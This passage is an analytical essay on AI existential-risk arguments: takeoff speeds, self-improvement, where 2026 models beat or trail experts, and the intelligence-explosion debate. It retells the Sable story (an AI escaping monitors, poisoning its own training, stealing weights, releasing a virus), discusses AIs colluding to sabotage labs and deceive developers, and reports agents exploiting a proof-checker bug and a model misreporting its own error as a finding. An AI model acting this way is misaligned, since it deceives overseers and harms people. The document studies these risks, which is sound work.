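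A critic who shows that an intelligence explosion won't happen refutes any argument that needs superintelligence within months, or a single project that leaves all others behind. The critic has not shown that AI will stop short of dangerous ability, that its goals will be harmless, or that people would win a struggle against it. Defenders can fall back on arguments without an explosion, as many do, but they can't then keep the 0.11. They have to defend the 0.05 separately, by explaining how slower and weaker AI leads to permanent loss.

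### Fast and slow takeoff

Disagreements about self-improvement have mostly been about speed. In his older writings, Yudkowsky described one AI improving itself until it exceeds all of humanity combined, passing from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time. His main opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, expected progress to come from many small innovations across many firms, so that no single project would get far ahead. MIRI published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

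The AI researcher Paul Christiano sided with Hanson. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform the economy and the world's armies, and whatever came next would arrive in a world full of AI nearly as good. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

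Even this "slow" takeoff would be fast by current standards, since a doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because so much happens before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky (2021) thought this was disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to be more years away. Christiano expected a slow takeoff but still gave a fast one a probability of about one third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

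Gradual progress can also be quick. Tom Davidson modelled a takeoff without sudden jumps. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

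In a fast takeoff, the worry is a single system, perhaps inside one company, that nobody has had time to study and no other AI can check. Other countries might learn of it only when it acts. In a slow takeoff, people would have years of practice with many capable systems, whose early failures would be public. But by the time any of these systems could take over, they would be running companies, power grids and weapons. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence, fits a slow takeoff much better than a fast one.

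The main dispute is over how much all that practice is worth. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test", because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Collier replied in *More Was Possible* (Asterisk magazine, 2025) that this assumes today's systems are too different from a future superintelligence for us to learn anything from them. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, she expects more than one shot. She also thinks events have gone against Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would pass quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, since it has spent years in between. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. She disagrees, because she thinks nobody can be certain of doom, or certain that present safety methods will fail, without assuming some radical break.

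Collier is right about the certainty, but the argument for a high risk needs much less. Even if progress is smooth, the first AI able to defeat humanity could still be a new kind of test. The model just before it may be almost as capable and have the same goals, but it has a strong reason to behave well because it would lose a fight. Developers can therefore learn little from its good behaviour about how the next model will act. This worry applies only to AI that can judge its own chances and hide its goals. If models reveal their goals long before they reach that point, gradual progress does give people several attempts to correct the problem.

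### A takeover that comes first

The middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story in which an AI takes over before it can improve itself. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs a new model, Sable, on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on hard mathematical problems. Within an hour, Sable is reasoning in a form that the company's monitors can't follow. It works out that it could achieve more without its restrictions, and that Galvanic will soon train it further on the night's work. So it repeats certain thoughts while proving a few theorems, and the training builds those thoughts into every later copy. Galvanic sells access to the copies. Running on customers' networks, they steal the model's weights and set up an unmonitored version on 2,000 chips of its own.

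Sable then tries to improve itself but finds it can't do so safely. More training would change its goals, and it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand. It turns to hacking, fraud and paid remote work, and it sabotages rival AI projects. It also builds a specialist AI that is better than it is at biomedicine but limited enough to follow orders, and uses it to design a virus that causes cancer. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and the survivors depend on AI for treatment and on robots for labour. Sable doesn't understand its own workings well enough to rewrite itself until three years after that first night. It then rapidly becomes a superintelligence.

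An AI might well find it easier to take over than to improve itself. Taking over requires overcoming people and their defences, while improving itself and keeping its goals requires solving a problem that human researchers have worked on for years without success. If takeover is easier, an AI could take over first and improve itself afterwards, so the difficulty of self-improvement would not protect anyone.

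The story is weak evidence because it is fiction and because it needs hacking, persuasion and virology all to go well without anyone noticing. Designing a new virus might take long rounds of laboratory experiments that no amount of thinking can replace. The story also still includes a sudden jump in ability. Galvanic's engineers have just given Sable long-term memory, reasoning in numbers instead of words, and a way to think better by using more chips. The jump therefore comes from human researchers, whereas in older versions it comes from self-improvement. The video channel AI in Context adapted the story without most of these inventions, and explains why in its list of changes from the book. Its Sable reasons in ordinary tokens and runs as many separate copies, but it also retrains its own weights, which reintroduces some self-modification.

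Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that an AI could become superintelligent before taking over. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events for their story. They consider it entirely plausible that Galvanic, the fictional company that built Sable, could simply have told Sable to improve itself, and that Sable would easily have reached superintelligence.

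### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, first wrote his paper on Sable's difficulty in 2023. He accepts the standard reasons for people to fear AI more capable than themselves, and argues that they apply equally to an AI considering whether to build a better one. When he writes that an AI would "fear" its successor, he means only that it would act as if it did.

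Salib argues that an AI may be unable to avoid the problem by giving its successor the same goal, because training both with the same reward can produce different goals. In his example, a developer rewards an AI for making paper clips. The AI makes them by bending metal, and training may leave it with the goal of bending metal rather than making clips. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster, and training leaves it with the goal of casting. The successor makes more clips, so by the developer's measure it is an improvement, but for the first AI it is a powerful rival that uses up metal.

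Researchers saw this kind of goal drift in an experiment that Salib cites. An AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and in training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it had no use for. The experiment supports the claim that a reward does not determine an AI's goal, but it did not test whether an AI would foresee this problem in a successor and hold back from building it.

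In Salib's account, what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to align a successor, meaning to make sure the successor shares its goals.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
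| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks that recognising the risk is easiest for an AI, improving AI is harder, and aligning a successor is hardest. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could already explain why one AI might threaten another, but was not much good at AI research. If AIs gain these abilities in that order, he predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have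 a fair chance to solve alignment first.

An AI could improve in ways that may be too small or too simple to threaten its goals, such as running on faster chips, using better tools or copying itself. Salib replies that faster chips might require a factory, which people would notice, and that copies could become rivals. If an AI's goal is to bend metal itself, its copy's goal is for the copy to bend the metal. He also points out that large groups often act against the wishes of their members. But in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated with only occasional conflict, although each had its own test to pass. An AI could also build a narrow helper, like Sable's biomedical specialist, that is better than its maker at one thing and too limited to rebel. An AI that took all of these steps could become much more dangerous, even if Salib is right that each achieves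 little compared with a redesign.

An AI might also solve the alignment problem for itself. Salib argues that it would be good news if this were easy, because people would solve it too. That follows only if they solve it at about the same time. A human-level AI running as millions of copies might solve it years before people do, and it would use the solution to preserve its own goals, not ours. It might also build a successor before it has a full solution. If developers are about to replace it with a model that has quite different goals, it might prefer a successor that probably shares most of its own. Salib recognises that people stop running obsolete models, but he treats this as a reason for an AI to obstruct human research, when it is equally a reason for the AI to improve itself quickly.

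The strongest objection is that developers will improve AI anyway. AI companies already use models to build better models, and competition pushes them to continue. Anthropic expects Claude to find ways of getting more from each chip "entirely by itself", according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). A model can help with this work without wanting to improve itself, and a developer can retrain or discard one that refuses. Salib concedes that people could push AI to superhuman levels directly. He also excludes AI tools that don't understand their own goals from his argument, though he considers their use in AI research a serious danger. His argument therefore makes it less likely that an AI would start the process on its own initiative, but has much less effect on how likely a company is to start it.

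Salib's remaining hope is that the AI systems would resist. They might coordinate better than people do, for instance by letting one another inspect their code, and there might be only a few of them at first. Together they could corrupt a laboratory's data, plant bugs, damage hardware or mislead researchers with false results. To do this, they would have to deceive their developers and sabotage their work without being stopped. The developers would then already have lost control of their systems, without any self-improvement.

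## Where AI exceeds human experts and where it does not

Carlsmith's version of the existential risk argument requires AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, while more demanding versions require AI that outperforms them at nearly everything. By December 2026, AI was ahead of the best human experts in a few fields and behind ordinary professionals in many others. The fields where it was ahead usually had a quick and reliable way to check whether an answer was right.

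### How a model can get better than its examples

Pretraining mostly trains a model to write what people would write. For each token, the model is penalised by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text in human writing. A pretrained model can contain more knowledge than any one person has because it is trained on much more text than a person reads, but pretraining doesn't reward it for improving on that text.

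In reinforcement learning with an automatic check, the model makes an attempt, y, at a problem, x, and a program returns a reward R(x, y), which is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. This calculation uses no human answers, so a correct proof gets a reward of 1 even if no mathematician would have thought of it, and a wrong one gets 0 even if every student makes the same mistake.

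The model must sometimes succeed, or training has no successes to reinforce. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Over 5,000 attempts, that chance is 99.3% if q is one in a thousand, but only 0.5% if q is one in a million. Pretraining on human work makes q high enough to start. Training on the successes then raises q, and the model begins to solve some problems it previously could not. This takes a huge number of attempts, so checking each one must be quick and use few resources.

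The classic example of AI exceeding human experts is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). They gave it the rules but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search then looked ahead from those suggestions and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The network learned to predict the search's moves and the results of the games, which made the next search stronger. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The team also trained a network on human experts' games, which predicted professionals' moves better but played worse.

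Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that language models could improve in a similar way. A developer would use extra compute to search for answers better than the model's first attempt, then train the next model on them. The rules of Go determine who won, but the developer would need some other way to judge which answers are better when the task is to write a business plan or a work of history.

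None of the substitutes is very good. Human judges are slow and can reward only the quality they can recognise. A second AI that imitates human judges is fast, but training will favour whatever that AI rates highly, even when the rating is wrong. A developer could also wait for real results, but a company's strategy may take years to show them, and luck affects the outcome. Nobody can run 5,000 attempts that way. Nobody yet knows how to build feedback that is plentiful, covers general ability and still works once AI is better than the people judging it. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem.

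Automatic checks can fail too. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which agents tried to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap the problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop it.

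### Mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). A month earlier, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of Erdős's problems, had put the problem among the ten most important, according to METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026).

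By July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to move every point in space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can undo the map. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check such a counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called this one extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

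On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a far more famous problem. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the number of primes below any given value stays very close to a certain estimate, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it ever since. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several different proof-checkers, but nobody can read it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for humans passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty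 of slop".

These results are superhuman in the sense that they beat the best human experts, but the amount of human help varied. Alpöge chose the direction of the Riemann proof, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a vital suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). An earlier, lesser result on the same problem needed less human help. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. METR, which quotes this prompt, warns that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

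AI also fails at most of the hard problems people give it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. A low success rate matters little when a proof-checker can identify the correct solutions. Without one, somebody has to read every manuscript to find the errors. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

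### Diagnosis and persuasion

Two results from 2026 come from fields that look much less like mathematics. In October, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, its diagnostic AI system. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

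The margin is very large, but the comparison is with generalists. A patient with a baffling illness would normally see a specialist, who might do much better than 36% in their own field, though no specialist covers all the fields these cases come from. Each case also had a known correct diagnosis, which makes diagnosis here easier to score, and probably easier to train for, than deciding with a patient what to do next.

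In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These opponents are much closer to the best humans than Microsoft's generalists were, and donations are a stronger test of persuasion than questionnaire answers. Although no program can prove that an argument is persuasive, anyone can measure its effect by running enough conversations and counting the donations.

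This matters more for existential risk than the theorems do, because manipulation is on Carlsmith's list of skills that bring power. But getting a stranger to donate is much easier than getting a general to hand over an army, because the general has colleagues to consult and time to think, and other AI systems may be advising him.

### Work that professionals still do better

In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that its model of the same name scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The model did less well on ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output as they would grade a colleague's. GPT-6 Astra's work met 65% of the requirements.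 Every piece would have needed revision or been discarded if an employee had submitted it.

The failures often came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart so crowded that it communicated very little, while Epoch's human designer produced a simple one. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

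Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also rated their own output above better human work.

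Epoch is one small organisation with its own tastes. The Remote Labor Index is a broader test that uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work, comparing it with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. Newer models would presumably score higher.

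Programming is in between. A computer can run tests on code, which gives developers a cheap check to train against, but code can pass every test and still be clumsy or solve the wrong problem. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a test from the coding company Cognition, therefore grades changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%. Maintainers turn down plenty of human contributions too, so this doesn't prove that the model is worse than a good programmer. But it is a long way from the near-perfect scores on tests that a computer can mark. (AI research, which mixes both kinds of work, is harder still: in an Epoch test that Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe, agents achieved at most 15% of the gains from one human invention.)

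*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a model that did expert work quickly but needed a person to identify its flaws. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model read Auden's published scholarship, built a website covering 35 major works and had other agents check its facts. Mollick thinks this work would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Mollick had to point out each problem, which the model then fixed within minutes.

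### Whether discovery has sped up

Test results and proofs of famous theorems may be misleading, since companies choose which ones to publicise. In an August 2026 note, METR instead used public records to check whether discoveries worldwide, whoever made them, had sped up around January 2026.

| Field | What METR counted | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
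| Security | Flaws disclosed in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Mathematics | New combinatorics preprints | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Mathematics | Solutions from a list of 100 open problems by the mathematician Ben Green | Just under 2 a year | 3 full or partial, 2 of them with AI |
| Algorithms | Rating of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | About 50 points a year | No acceleration |
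| Algorithms | Theoretical speed limit for multiplying large matrices | Tiny gains since 2010 | No acceleration |

Security research has sped up sharply. AI found at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, though only 11% of those in Firefox show any sign of AI involvement. The number of flaws of the most serious kinds rose less than the number of minor ones. Attackers haven't kept up so far. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws rose by 45% on the previous six months, while the number of exploited flaws rose by 10%. That gap may not last, because attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

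In a note, METR concluded that mathematics was probably accelerating but that the acceleration was hard to measure. More preprints do not necessarily mean more knowledge, and lists of great problems have too few entries for statistical analysis. METR published the note before OpenAI's October manuscripts and the Riemann proof came out, so its conclusion now looks too cautious.

AI's record on algorithms is puzzling, because METR followed seven series and each has a simple numerical score, which should suit AI. In one of them, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. AI has made five credited contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the progress. Perhaps people have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than to improve algorithms, or these problems are harder for language models, or the data are worse. AI companies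 may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, which METR considers quite plausible. Whatever the explanation, superhuman results are possible when answers are easy to check, but they are not guaranteed.

### Will the gap close?

Some people see AI's unevenness as a passing stage. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 16% in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). The best score on Epoch's office tasks rose from 65% to 82% between two rounds only weeks apart, although the rounds may not be strictly comparable. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch's staff now leave some of that work to AI. If this continues, AI will overtake professionals at one task after another, with open-ended tasks coming last.

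The strategy video game Slay the Spire provides less convincing evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That is very fast progress, but success is easy to check in the game, as it is in Go and mathematics.

Others expect AI to remain better at tasks with verifiable answers than at open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between its performance on the two. One reason is that each new generation of chips and methods allows more attempts in training, and more attempts help most where a computer can mark them. AI could in principle mark open-ended work too, but models that prefer their own output to better human work, as they did in Epoch's tests, are poor markers. Training on their marks could reinforce the faults they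 miss.

So a lot depends on whether AI's judgement improves along with its other skills. The rising scores suggest that it does, at least up to the level of the people who write the requirements. Improving beyond that level is harder, because it's unclear who could recognise the improvement. One way around this is to give a messy job definite answers, as Microsoft did in medicine by using cases that doctors had already diagnosed. Developers can do the same wherever the right answer eventually becomes known, such as in forecasting or engineering. It would not work for taste, or for strategy in unprecedented situations.

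Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about AI progress in general than about any single method. They reserve the term "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. They discuss four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could all happen at once. Developers could keep adding compute and data, or find an approach that departs from today's neural networks. Large groups of AI agents could become far more capable than their members, or AI could speed up its own development. They think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together, because software can run faster on better chips, make perfect copies of itself and share what each copy learns.

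Most of the obstacles they list concern how long progress can continue, but one, the "abstraction barrier", would limit what AI can discover. It is the hypothesis that a system trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot invent fundamentally new ones. They think a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If they are right, AI would need to form new concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world, at the speed of experiments.

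Nobody has run that experiment, and the mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the question. The Jacobian counterexample answered a question that people had posed using concepts they had invented. The Riemann proof might contain new concepts, but mathematicians can't yet tell because it is 17 million lines long and has no readable version. AlphaGo Zero did find strategies that surprised professional players, but it was given the rules of Go.

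If the gap persists, an AI might be excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at running a long campaign against humanity, because it can't practice such a campaign thousands of times with automatic scoring. That would make a takeover less likely, but many parts of a takeover do have clear tests, such as whether a break-in worked, money arrived in an account, or a person agreed to help. An AI could become superhuman at each of these tasks while planning no better than a competent human, and humans with that level of skill have overthrown governments.

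## Whether AI that designs better AI must lead to runaway growth

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Written out as steps, his argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
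4. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because a machine could be a better designer than people without being able to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers closes part of this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design something better than anything people can design, then it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

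This produces a series of ever better machines, but the improvements could shrink. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series outperforms its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even if the series is endless. Good tacitly assumes that each gain in design ability leads to an equal or larger gain in the next generation.

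### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers states this premise openly. He expects AI at least as intelligent as an average human within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human within decades of that, and then, within further decades, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Wars, shortages or a decision not to build such systems could prevent any of these steps. The last step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If Iₙ is the intelligence of the nth generation, this means

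Iₙ₊₁ / Iₙ ≥ Iₙ / Iₙ₋₁

If the first gain is 10%, intelligence grows at least a hundredfold in 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence.

The ratios make sense only if intelligence has a natural scale. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, such as a logarithmic scale, where 10, 100 and 1,000 become 1, 2 and 3. He therefore offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence, in which any ability that helps to build systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, could grow explosively. Other abilities would grow with it if they were closely enough correlated. He accepts that it is an open question whether skill at programming brings skill at science or warfare. The uneven abilities of the 2026 models suggest that the correlation can be weak.

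His evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad calls this the observational argument and objects that it relies on a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad also objects that intelligence is not the same as design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are correct, and they leave the thesis unsupported, but they don't refute it.

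In a second article called *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on the first and regretted that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, on which he thought his argument might largely depend. He also repeated a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" who surpassed all existing teachers could train even better teachers, so there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because human brains can absorb only so much. AI design may be different, but the parody shows that Good's wording alone can't establish this.

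As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if AI could not become much more intelligent in kind, it could become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that does in one second what took hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project five years, and thinks it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom replaced the comparison of generations with a rate, which Thorstad gives as

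rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. Suppose a system contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = kI, which is exponential growth and may be quite slow.

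Bostrom gets runaway growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so each unit of intelligence is easier to add than the last. If people also keep contributing a fixed effort, equal to the system's own at the start, then dI/dt = kI(1 + I), with I starting at 1. Setting k so that people alone would double I every 18 months gives the figures Thorstad quotes from Bostrom. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

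The argument for runaway growth therefore depends on falling recalcitrance. Bostrom defends this premise by pointing to Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. If roughly constant effort doubled computing capacity every 18 months, then recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold. He adds that intelligence did not double along with the hardware, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

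Thorstad's conclusion from the eighteenfold figure holds only if intelligence grows much more slowly than transistor counts. Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit, not per doubling. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three million times over those 43 years, so a doubling at the end added about three million times as many transistors as one at the beginning. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. But if each doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence did rise eighteenfold.

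Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are mostly possibilities. He suggests, for example, that an AI might gain a lot by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad points out that humanity already has the library and has gained only a limited amount from it. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever piece of software might produce superintelligence in one leap. Thorstad accepts that this could happen but asks for evidence that it is likely.

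### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins his own case by arguing that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, since he thinks most rapid growth eventually levels off. An explosion would require sustained growth that is faster than exponential, or at least very fast exponential growth. Exponential growth of 2% a year takes almost 350 years to multiply something by a thousand, and even doubling every two years takes 20. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

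How extraordinary runaway growth would be depends on which history one compares it with. In the comments on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, one reader argued that economic growth has sped up over the long run, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. Thorstad addressed a similar point in the comments on Harris (2024), another post titled *Summary*, saying that economies had moved from slower to faster kinds of growth but that the fastest growth ever sustained was exponential. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that moving from slower to faster growth sounds very much like acceleration. They mostly agree about the past but disagree about what it makes likely, which no theorem can settle.

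How long the growth must last also depends on what the argument uses it to show. Thorstad needs sustained growth because he is discussing machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An argument like Carlsmith's, which requires superhuman skill only at some tasks that bring power, could work with a much shorter burst of growth.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. AI researchers might be better at finding ideas, but they too would be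 left with the harder ones.

However, ideas can get harder to find while progress speeds up. In the discussion of Harris's post, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI cited work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on economic models in which strong diminishing returns coexist with explosive growth. In an ordinary economy, a country that gets richer doesn't automatically get more researchers. But if AI can do most economically useful work, the economy can spend its extra output on more AI workers, which produce more ideas and output, and that output can fund still more workers.

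Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. His paper supports this, since it cites models of explosive growth that include them. But the objection then depends on whether research effort or research difficulty grows faster, and the estimates for AI are still uncertain. His examples from medicine and farming can't settle that question, because better drugs don't produce more drug researchers.

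Harris had a different objection, which was that AI could do most human jobs and make the economy grow ten times faster without being clever enough to overpower anyone. This is a fair criticism of inferring superintelligence from economic growth. But a commenter on the other *Summary* argued that the strongest case doesn't need a measure of intelligence. If the price of a year's worth of research falls fast enough, AI will soon supply far more intellectual labour than people do, and in practice that may matter as much as having cleverer individuals.

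There are limits to what extra labour can do. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people, who coordinated online with the help of four strong players. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) cites this game to argue that human minds combine badly because speech carries so little information. AI copies could exchange far more. Still, the game suggests that the number of researchers alone is a poor guide to how much they can achieve together.

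Bottlenecks are Thorstad's third reason. If nine-tenths of a process can run faster but the rest can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. With a fraction f that stays at its old speed, and everything else running s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

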